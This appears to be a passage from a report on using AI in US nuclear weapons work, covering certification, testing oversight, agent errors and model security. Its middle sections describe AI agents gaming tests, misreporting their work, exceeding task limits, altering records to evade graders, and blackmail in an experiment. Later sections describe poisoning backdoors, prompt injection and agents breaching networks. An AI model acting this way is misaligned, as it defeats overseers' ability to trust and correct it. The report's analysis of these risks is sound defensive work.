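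Suppose a program should send the arming signal only if two crew members have consented and the target is valid. These three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, and a reviewer can confirm that exactly one leads to the signal. The reviewer then knows what that part of the program will do in every case, including cases nobody thought to test.

This is much harder to do with a neural network. A reviewer could understand every line of its source code, which may be a few hundred lines of multiplication and addition, but the network's behaviour depends on its weights. There may be millions of them, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "both crew members must consent". Reviewers couldn't exclude the weights as mere data, because the Air Force counts parameters and data files that affect a weapon's operation as software.

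Some of the usual software checks are also of little use for neural networks. The Air Force prefers to confirm that tests run every line of code, because unused code might hide a fault or a malicious instruction. But a single input runs every line of a simple neural network, so one test would achieve full coverage without showing reviewers how the network handles other inputs.

Very small networks are an exception. For one type of memory-management software, the Air Force accepts a test of every possible address instead of imposing its usual ban. A network with four inputs, each with 256 possible values, has about 4.3 billion input combinations, and a computer could try them all. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions, so nobody could test an image classifier this way.

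### Certification and retraining

The strictest review of this software is the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis. A team with its own management and funding carries it out, and its members can't belong to the company or agency that wrote the program. After leaving the team, they can't join the developers for at least three years. The team looks for sabotage as well as mistakes, and it writes its own tests and keeps them secret from the developers. It should also rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result, bit for bit, with the copy the developers delivered.

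A cross-check team could apply some of these methods to a learned model. Secret tests would be even more valuable, because developers could train the model on any tests they had seen. Rebuilding the model would be harder. The team would need the training data and would have to repeat the training. Training usually involves random choices, so the new weights would match the old ones only if the developers had recorded and controlled every step. For a frontier model, the team would also need its maker's cooperation and an enormous amount of computing. Los Alamos has the weights of OpenAI's o3, but it couldn't do this check with the weights alone.

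The Air Force puts into service only the exact software version it has certified. Software is nuclear-critical if it could alter the signals that ready a weapon or block the command that makes it safe. Any change to nuclear-critical software restarts its certification. Even moving unchanged software to a different processor can require a new cross-check.

When programmers change ten lines of ordinary code, reviewers can trace which functions those lines affect and concentrate on them, but retraining a model can change every weight at once. Under the rule of three, trials passed before retraining therefore don't count towards the retrained model's record, even if there were three million of them. Testers can rerun the trials automatically, but if developers keep choosing the retrained version that scores best on them, a clean record gradually becomes weaker evidence. A model that kept learning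 in service would lose its certificate at the first update, because it would no longer match the certified copy.

For nuclear-critical software, the Air Force rules out continuous delivery, the commercial practice of sending out updates as soon as they pass the developer's own tests. A machine-learned component in such a system would have to stay unchanged between certifications. This conflicts with the way companies develop AI. They release new frontier models many times a year, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced ones rapidly, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*.

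Freezing a model lets operators learn its faults and testers keep adding to the same test record. But conditions change. A classifier trained to recognise today's missiles may do badly when another country introduces a new one, and the Air Force would then have to choose between an outdated certified model and a better one that it had not yet certified.

The rules may change. In 2025, more than 80 specialists met to rewrite the software manual, partly to keep up with new technology, and the Air Force expected to publish the result that year. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* quotes the division's chief, Colonel Andrew Lazar, who promised to help systems meet Pentagon standards and reach the forces "without slowing you down". The rewrite could help by stating what evidence a learned component needs, which the current manual's chapters don't cover.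 It would do harm if it relaxed the requirement for auditable code without an equally strong replacement.

### Confining AI behind an interlock

Engineers may not need to verify the AI if they can put a simple interlock, which they can verify, between it and the weapon. If the weapon can't fire until the interlock opens, an accidental firing can't be more likely than the interlock opening wrongly, however bad the model is.

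The Air Force's software manual already uses this idea for conventional programs. It suggests a small device that checks for a regular "keep alive" message from the main processor and shuts off all critical functions if the message stops. Program offices may also update less important software continuously, as long as the nuclear-critical software only sends out reports on its own status and can't accept data or commands in return.

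This answer is convincing for some uses. A maintenance model that reads a missile's status over a one-way link and predicts which part will fail next could be updated every week, because it would have no path to the launch controls, whatever mistakes it made.

An interlock also works when engineers can describe a wrong answer in simple terms. A guided missile has to confirm that it is heading for an authorised target before it can detonate. If a learned model estimated the missile's position from camera images, a few lines of ordinary code could compare that estimate with one from the gyroscopes and prevent a detonation if the two differed too much. Reviewers could read the comparison code, though the Air Force would probably still require a full cross-check of it.

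No such simple comparison exists for a model that assesses whether an attack is under way. An interlock can check that two officers turned their keys, but not that the warning they acted on was true. The second surety standard makes an exception for orders from competent authority, so if a President ordered a launch because of a false warning, the order would still be valid and the locks would open as designed.

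Targeting has a similar gap. The Air Force doesn't require nuclear safety certification for the software that plans aircraft missions, on the grounds that a person establishes human intent by entering the target data into the weapon system. An AI model could therefore suggest coordinates for a crew member to type in, and the certified software would treat them as the crew member's own choice even if nobody had checked the reasoning behind them.

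Interlocks do little to make a weapon work when ordered. If a model that routes messages loses a genuine order, the weapon stays safe, but the failure counts against reliability. A strict interlock may even reduce reliability by blocking correct outputs that look unusual. To meet the reliability requirement, the forces need a second route for orders that doesn't depend on the model.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

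Software that interprets warnings or helps staff plan doesn't itself send the signals that arm or launch a weapon, so its safety probably depends more on the Pentagon's ordinary testing. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether new systems work in realistic conditions, independently of the programmes that buy them. In May 2025 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

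Published figures for the size of the cut to the Pentagon's testing office range from about half to three-quarters because they use different baselines. Many of the office's 126 posts were empty. It had 94 staff, including 12 from the armed forces, and the order allowed 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth described the lost functions as redundant or not required by law, and expected the cut to save $300 million a year.

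The number of programmes that the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. The remaining staff told auditors for GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that they were now each responsible for more programmes, often outside their own field. They also worried that the armed forces might use a fast-track buying route to avoid some of the tests. The office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route. GAO warned that weapons could reach the forces with undocumented faults, though it didn't identify a case of this happening.

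Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. On 30 July 2026 it withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts from the reports into a detailed picture of American weaknesses. The concern is reasonable, but the reports covered nuclear programmes such as the Columbia submarine and were one of the few public sources on whether such systems had passed their tests.

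The Pentagon has written guidance on testing AI. Less than six months before the cuts, the same office issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024), on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In a later guidebook for developers of autonomous systems, the Department of Defense (2025) recommends deliberately trying to make a system fail, certifying it for specific tasks, and using "runtime assurance", in which other software monitors the system while it operates. It also recommends assurance cases, which are written arguments that connect each safety claim to its evidence.

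Somebody has to judge whether those arguments are sound. The Senate committee's draft defence act would give the test office new duties to check autonomous weapons and military AI, and set up a register of failures and near misses. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

### A framework for assessing models

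Congress has also ordered a more general system for assessing AI. Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026. The team has until June 2027 to produce a standard framework for assessing AI models, and the Pentagon then has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. The framework must cover performance, testing, security and ethical principles, with more demanding assessments for riskier uses. Congress set no minimum standard of performance and didn't say how to measure the risk of a use.

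The definition of a major system could leave out many nuclear uses. It excludes any system with fewer than 500 users a year in the department, and any that staff use only for research, development or testing. A planning aid with 40 users at STRATCOM would not count. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems in the most consequential roles may have only a few users, and that it is unclear how the Pentagon will assess them. The section applies only to the Department of Defense, so it doesn't cover models at NNSA's laboratories.

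A meeting of more than 60 AI and nuclear specialists in February 2026 produced a more specialised proposal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports their concern that AI models are "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, which makes a general certificate hard to trust. It proposes a separate testing regime for nuclear-related AI. Testers would check each use for false alarms, deliberate manipulation and changes in performance over time, and would test the people and the model together in realistic conditions.

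Tests of the whole team would fill the gap that interlocks leave, because they could show whether officers catch a false warning. At one drill each working day, 300 independent drills would take more than a year, and by the rule of three, completing them all without a serious mistake would show only that the failure rate was below 1 per cent. That could be enough to show whether officers do better or worse with the model than without it, but not to support a claim that the failure rate is anywhere near one in a million.

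The proposal would also require a new review, with new tests, before a tool was used for a more sensitive task. For example, if the Air Force had approved a model for scheduling missile repairs, it couldn't rely on that approval to let the model advise commanders on which missiles were ready to launch.

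## Errors and unintended conduct by general-purpose models

Testers of general-purpose models need to know about at least three kinds of fault. A model may confabulate, which means stating something false as fact. It may follow the literal wording of a task while defeating its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking or cheating. An agent may also act outside the limits its users set, for example by opening files without permission. Each fault has its own cause in training, and a check that catches one can miss the others. People often confuse them because any of them can spoil a piece of work.

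### Invented and misplaced facts

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of text. This teaches it what a plausible answer looks like, even where the text does not contain the true one, so it can produce answers that are plausible but false. Later training can make this worse by rewarding guesses. If a correct answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so the model scores higher by guessing than by saying it does not know.

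In weapons engineering, a general-purpose model could invent a material property. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to simulate a nickel-alloy bracket when the database has no figure for the alloy's strength at 900°C. The agent makes one up, such as 310 megapascals, and carries on. The figure is plausible and the simulation runs normally, so nobody finds the error unless they ask where the figure came from.

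Agents in the Earth sciences have done much the same. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) reports that when a download failed, agents filled the gap with random numbers and labelled them as the output of a climate or weather model. Agents also invented lookup tables and cited real datasets as their source. In one literature search, 7 of the 21 references an agent cited had never appeared in its search results. The developers now ban all substitutes, so a tool that can't reach its source has to report a failure and name what is missing. A weapons laboratory could apply the same rule to data on material properties.

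In papers written by AI agents, real numbers in the wrong place may be a bigger problem than invented ones. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of nine agents on 15 open research problems, nearly all from scientists with ties to Department of Energy laboratories, including the three weapons laboratories. NNSA paid for part of the work. Each agent wrote a paper on each problem, and an AI judge graded the 135 papers against conditions the scientists had approved. No paper met all the conditions. The judge failed 114 on integrity, most often because the paper didn't match the agent's code or its recorded results. In 68 papers, the agent claimed to have completed work it hadn't done.

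In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) then traced 256 numbers from 18 of these papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, run or measurement. For the bracket, the equivalent would be reporting a genuine room-temperature strength as the strength at 900°C. Checks that simply searched the files for each number missed 87 to 95 per cent of these errors.

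Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program that looks for the run behind each number. People confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but it could certify only about a quarter of the numbers it examined, and most of the rest were sound too. Engineers could use such a program to trace fewer figures themselves, but they shouldn't treat an uncertified figure as false. The total of 114 failures also depends on which model grades the papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 papers with another company's model, twice as many passed.

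### Passing the check without doing the work

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, software scores the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. If a model passes a programming test by writing code that works only for that test, training strengthens this shortcut just as it would strengthen writing code that solves the problem in general.

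Suppose an engineer asks an agent to design a test-vehicle shell that keeps its payload below 80°C in flight. The honest solution may be a thicker wall, which adds weight. But the agent could also pass the temperature check by ending the simulated flight early, or by using mesh cells so large that they average out a hot spot. It would then report "78°C, pass". Because the simulation produced that number, someone looking for invented facts would find nothing wrong.

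METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found that o3, the OpenAI model that Los Alamos installed in 2025, cheated in some runs. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how its staff first checked runs with unusually high scores. Where they found cheating, they read all the other runs of the same kind and found many more attempts, most of which had gone unnoticed because they failed.

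Two groups have published rates for newer models. The AI security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios and released its results in December 2026. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* report those results. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, has a separate test called CheatBench, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports its results.

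| Model | Cheating rate, Gray Swan | Cheating rate, CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | 39% |
| Grok | 50.9% (version 4.7) | 78% |
| Gemini | 62.8% (version 3.8 Flash) | 75% |

Both tests show very large differences between models, but the rates of cheating differ from one test to the other. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated almost three times as often on CheatBench as on Gray Swan's test. OpenAI's models took the first four places on Gray Swan's list, but on CheatBench the second-best model, Muse Spark, cheated 39 per cent of the time, so any OpenAI model in that test cheated at least that often. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a published rate applies to weapons work.

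Even at the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent of the shortcuts open to it, an agent has a 55 per cent chance of taking at least one shortcut over 100 opportunities. At 4.1 per cent, the chance is 98 per cent. Gray Swan argues for a target very close to zero for this reason, though many steps in ordinary engineering offer no shortcut.

Some users also doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra is as well behaved as its score suggests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it matters if a laboratory plans to have one model grade another's designs.

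Asking the model whether it cheated is unlikely to help. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute found that models failed to acknowledge their cheating, according to CyberScoop. When a user challenged them, they said the cheating was wrong less than half the time. More capable models were no more likely to cheat than weaker ones, and the institute's researchers suspect that some models cheat more than others because of how companies train them.

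### Acting outside the limits

Developers also reward agents for finishing long tasks, which trains them to try another route when one fails. This persistence is useful unless the user has ruled out the next route. The model processes an instruction such as "do not change the load" only as more text, and training may have given that instruction less influence than the goal of finishing. File permissions are more dependable because the operating system enforces them whatever the model produces.

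An agent that has failed fifty times to make a part light enough might edit the file that sets the load the part must bear. It might also search for help in another warhead's reports, which its user isn't cleared to read. That would be a security breach even if the resulting design were perfect.

Mild unintended conduct is common. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found 21 in which the agent, without permission, ran fewer experiments than required, used an easier comparison or narrowed the goal. More serious cases appear in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and hid or disguised what it had done.

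In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored.

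The test's designers unintentionally gave many of these agents an impossible task. Engineers can face impossible tasks too, such as when a customer asks for a part that is lighter, stronger and cheaper than any real material allows. Before relying on an agent, a laboratory should find out what it does when no design meets the requirements.

Scientific American compares the OpenAI case with one at Meta, where a testing error gave a model internet access and the model then exploited a weakness at another company. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to people grouping such incidents together, because different things failed. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their containment, whereas people at Meta had left one open by mistake. Stronger barriers would help in the first case, and a second person checking the set-up might have prevented the Meta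 incident.

### When a model recognises a test

These measurements are useful only if models behave in tests much as they do in real work. In *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model learned from a fictional company's emails that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the executive in 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only 6.5 per cent of runs where it wrote that it was probably in a test.

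The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, and newer models have since replaced Claude Opus 4. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents also acted on what they inferred about their assessment. They expected a grader to read the records of their work and looked for ways to alter them. METR found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scoring didn't actually involve a grader reading the records. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, told IT Brew that companies may inadvertently train models to evade monitors, because evasion can be the most efficient way to earn a reward.

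This weakens any failure rate calculated with the rule of three, because the rule requires trials that represent real use. If a model cuts corners in 5 per cent of real tasks but almost never in tasks that look like tests, it could pass thousands of trials in a row. Testers can reduce the problem by building tests from past work, with the same files, tools and untidy instructions. They can also read a random sample of records from daily use and compare the failure rate there with the rate in tests.

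### How errors build up over a long task

Designing a part can take an agent hundreds of steps, such as looking up a property, writing an input file or reading a result. If each step carries an independent 1 per cent chance of an error that the agent doesn't detect, the chance of at least one in 200 steps is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

If a reviewer catches 95 per cent of these errors, the chance of an undetected error at each step falls from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent. The chance of at least one undetected error over 200 steps is then 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent.

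| Share of errors that review catches | Chance that at least one survives 200 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 10% |
| 99% | 2% |

Real errors aren't fully independent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, and the 46 per cent success rate would fall to about 21 per cent. The smaller drop suggests that failures cluster, with the agents failing some tasks whatever their length and doing well throughout on others. The simple formula may therefore overstate how quickly risk grows. The estimated completion rates have also risen quickly, from 23 and 13 per cent in March.

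A more serious doubt is whether a review would catch 95 per cent of errors, especially if the agent reviews itself. Lee and colleagues found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58 of the 64 runs. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the schedule. It then used the same schedule to write a program that checked whether everything was complete, and the program reported that all 41 scheduled runs had finished. An engineer comparing the results with the original plan would have found the gap, but the agent's check would have missed it however many times it was run.

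Epoch AI, a research group, found similar weaknesses when it graded models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 the best two models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). One of them, GPT-6 Astra, set a limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An agent that made the same mistake in a warhead simulation could report a fault in its own settings as a fault in the weapon.

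By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. None of the six models in that round met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A laboratory would therefore have reason to distrust a model's choice between its own design and an engineer's.

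### Choosing among thousands of designs

NNSA responds to such worries by saying that people make the final selection, as they did for the Aires Tide test vehicle. This is a good defence against many errors, because engineers don't need to know how an agent reached a design if they can simulate and test the finished part themselves. An error that affected only rejected designs may also do no harm.

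The defence is weaker when people rely on the agent's scores to decide which designs to look at. Spending two minutes on each of 5,000 designs would take about four working weeks, so engineers will usually sort them by score and examine only the best. Suppose 50 of the designs (1 per cent) have falsely good scores because of a shortcut or a wrong number. If engineers keep the top 100, all 50 could be among them, making up half of the designs they examine. METR used the same effect when it looked for cheating among the highest scores.

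Luck can have a similar effect. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to discover new machine-learning methods and achieved at most 15 per cent of the gains of a method developed by people. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe how agents in this test ran many nearly identical versions, submitted the best result for each dataset, and barely disclosed this. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the selection that broke the task's rules was removed.

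Reviewers also can't find an error by comparing designs if all the designs share it. If the agent used 310 megapascals for an alloy whose true strength is 240, every design will look stronger than it is, and the best one may still look better than the rest. Reviewers won't see a good design that the agent wrongly rejected, or a family of shapes that it never tried.

Engineers can catch these problems by rerunning the finalists with their own settings and with material properties from the original measurements, and by checking rejected designs at random. If 3 per cent of the rejected designs have a particular fault, a sample of 100 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. These checks would take days instead of weeks, because they cover only the finalists and the sample. For non-nuclear parts, a physical test then provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model.

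### What carries over to isolated laboratory systems

Disconnecting a model from the internet, as Los Alamos has done with OpenAI's, doesn't change its weights, so any tendency to confabulate or cheat remains. METR's evidence is particularly relevant because it concerns o3 itself. Laboratories that host a model themselves also depend heavily on its training. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, made this point about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, saying that organisations hosting them need good behaviour to be built in.

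Isolation greatly reduces the danger of an agent attacking an outside company, but it offers less protection inside the laboratory, where one supercomputer may hold many projects with different access rules. OpenAI's agents first crossed the boundaries separating them from one another, and a laboratory that runs many agents on a shared machine would also have to secure such boundaries.

Investigating an incident would also be difficult. METR had more than a thousand very long records to read, so it had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". A weapons laboratory could assign only people with the right clearances, and might have no second model on the classified network to help them.

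No public study has measured how often these failures occur in classified weapons work. *Into the Unknown* comes closest, but its agents worked alone, with internet access, on unclassified problems. A scientist who works alongside a model may catch errors that an agent working alone would leave in. But models may have had little public text about some weapons materials to learn from, which could make confabulation more common. The Federation of American Scientists recommends measuring confabulation on data relevant to the intended use, even when that data is highly sensitive. Nobody has shown whether a model on a classified network would recognise when it is being tested.

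The laboratories could begin with old design problems whose answers they already know. They could remove one material property from the database, or add a requirement that no design can meet, and count how often the agent reports the problem instead of working around it. Such tests can run automatically, so the laboratories could do hundreds and repeat them for every new model they install.

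## Security of models, data and suppliers

Confabulation and cheating are unplanned faults, but an adversary can also make a model fail on purpose. Failure rates measured in ordinary use mean much less against such an adversary. Suppose a warning classifier gets only one input in a billion wrong when inputs arrive by chance. An adversary who knows which input causes the error can supply it on the day of an attack and make the classifier fail every time.

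### How an adversary could attack a model

An adversary could corrupt a model's training data, alter the finished model, feed it deceptive inputs, or steal it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that tampering with data, code or inputs could distort early-warning analysis or leak secrets, and that such tampering could spread unnoticed because large models are opaque.

| Attack | What the adversary needs | Possible effect on warhead work | Possible effect on warning |
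|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupting training data | A way to add or change examples | A surrogate overstates one design's margin | A classifier misses one type of missile |
| Altering the finished model | Access to its weights or software | An assistant gives false data for one project | The system ignores a chosen signal |
| Misleading inputs | Influence over what the model reads or the sensor detects | An agent obeys text hidden in a document | A classifier labels a decoy as an attack |
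| Theft | A copy of the weights, or enough of the model's answers | The adversary gains design knowledge | The adversary can look for blind spots in private |

Corrupting the data or altering the model can leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor therefore passes ordinary tests. Engineers have a good defence for surrogates, because they can rerun any important case in the original physics code. A warning classifier has no such reference for an attack that nobody has seen, so its developers have to protect the training data from the start.

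Misleading inputs are a particular problem for general-purpose models, which receive the user's instructions and the documents they read as one stream of text. A model can therefore treat a sentence in a document as a command. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in the company's ChatGPT Agent. The testers first thought that attackers couldn't use either flaw, and a reviewer who rated each one separately might have dismissed both. The testers then combined the flaws with a misleading input, and the attack worked in about half of their attempts. A real attacker could have controlled any computer the agent could reach in that session.

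Someone who stole a model would gain the information it encodes and a private copy on which to practise attacks. The file may also be small. A surrogate model with a million four-byte weights takes up 4 megabytes, about as much as a photograph, even if the simulations used to train it needed a supercomputer.

A thief can copy a model's abilities without its weights by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. *License to Distill*, from the investment firm Variant, reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities this way on an industrial scale. Engineers build a surrogate from a physics code in much the same way, so anyone who could query the surrogate without limit might copy it in turn. Laboratories can make this harder by logging and limiting queries.

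### How few poisoned documents are enough

Frontier models learn largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

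Models of every size acquired the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, but none did from 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. If an attacker had to poison 0.1 per cent, a share used in earlier work, they would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

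The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that adapts a model to a particular use. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests when they included the exact phrase. The model refused them when the phrase was missing or only similar, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have seen nothing wrong. NNSA plans to adapt general-purpose models with classified data, which would involve this kind of training. An outsider couldn't easily reach that data, but one employee might be able to add a few hundred documents to it.

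These results don't show that poisoning a frontier model would be easy. The backdoors were simple, chosen partly because they were easy to measure, and nobody has shown that 250 documents could make a model misstate one property of plutonium while getting everything else right. Frontier models also have many more than 13 billion weights. One of the backdoors slowly weakened when the team continued training on clean text, and companies give their models a great deal of later training. An attacker would also have to get the documents past a company's filters. The figure of 250 doesn't apply to surrogates, because they learn from simulation results instead of text.

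A laboratory could look for a backdoor by comparing models from two companies, but this fails if both companies trained on the same poisoned web pages. Agreement between the models would then be weak evidence that neither has a backdoor, just as agreement between satellite and radar alarms is weak evidence of an attack if both alarms come from one source.

### Secrets in one place

Security officers protect nuclear secrets partly by keeping them apart. To read a set of records, a person needs both a clearance and a work-related reason, so someone who designs detonators for one warhead can't normally read about the plutonium core of another. Training a single model on all the records removes this separation, because its weights combine information from every document without keeping the access rules. The model's answers may then reveal information from a file that the user isn't allowed to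 open.

Suppose 200 people work on ten secret projects, 20 on each, and each person has a one in 10,000 chance per year of leaking everything they can reach. The chance of at least one leak is about 2 per cent a year. If they all use one model trained on all ten projects, the chance of a leak stays the same, but one leak could expose ten projects instead of one.

The Federation of American Scientists considers AI that models warhead ageing less risky in operation than AI in warning systems, but points out that an insecure model could still leak technical data about weapons. A model can also reveal a secret by combining facts that are harmless on their own. The Pentagon withdrew its old test reports for this reason.

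The laboratories can avoid much of this danger by keeping the records in a database instead of training the model on them. The model would then read only the files that the user is allowed to open. Removing a record would also be simple, whereas removing its influence from a trained model could require retraining it. But a model that reads a few files at a time may miss a pattern that runs through decades of test results, and finding such patterns is one of NNSA's main reasons for using AI.

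### What isolation prevents

Los Alamos runs OpenAI's model on a network with no internet connection. This stops outsiders from reaching the model directly and makes it much harder to send stolen data out. But a backdoor planted before delivery would arrive with the weights. Isolation also offers little protection against a disloyal employee, or against misleading text in a document that someone brings in for the model to read. New software also has to come from outside, and an attacker could exploit any delivery.

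The security of isolated networks depends heavily on the people who work on them. The United States already uses its Personnel Reliability Program to vet staff who handle nuclear weapons. In a paper published by the Federation of American Scientists, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that the programme will need to expand as AI enters nuclear command systems.

NNSA's classified cloud with Amazon is the first to receive agency-wide authorisation for secret and restricted data, according to FedScoop. Restricted data is the legal category that covers the design of nuclear weapons. A classified cloud can be as isolated from the internet as a laboratory's own computer. The main difference is that many projects share its hardware and management software, so a flaw in either could expose all of them. But engineers can also fix a shared flaw once instead of at every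 site. Testers should concentrate on the barriers between projects, because how far an intruder could get depends on them.

### AI against a hardened network

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported a test of what AI agents can do inside a well-protected network. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of a company doing sensitive research, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike the institute's earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no planted way in.

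The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems, and the testers gave them no further guidance. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the successful models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

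| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs give 95 per cent confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is above 78 per cent in these conditions. But the conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection, but nobody was watching for intruders. Some Windows defences were off because they didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems earlier than the testers intended, though still without passwords.

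Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, supports his caution. In tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

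Some of Zero Energy's conditions make it more relevant to a weapons laboratory than to most companies. The models had no internet access, so they succeeded without outside help. The institute noted that few companies still keep their whole network on their own premises, as Zero Energy's fictional company did, but isolated classified networks are built that way. Because of the set-up mistake, the models also started roughly where a hijacked agent already working inside a laboratory would.

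Rapid progress in AI makes it harder to protect equipment that has to last for decades. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier and easier network simulation, in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to the UK AI Security Institute. By December, the two Astra models were completing the harder one every time. Haigh expects open-weight models to have comparable abilities during 2027. Sentinel missiles may still be in service around 2080. Their designers can't know what attackers will be able to do by then, so they need to make the missiles' defences easy to replace.

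The NCSC advises organisations to repair flaws within hours, which is difficult for nuclear-critical software because any change restarts its certification. One-way links reduce this problem for less important software, but repairs to the certified part still have to wait for approval. The NCSC also recommends reviewing any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier. The Sentinel, Columbia submarine and B-21 bomber programmes all began before then, so their offices have good reason to redo their early risk analyses.

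### Finding flaws before an attacker does

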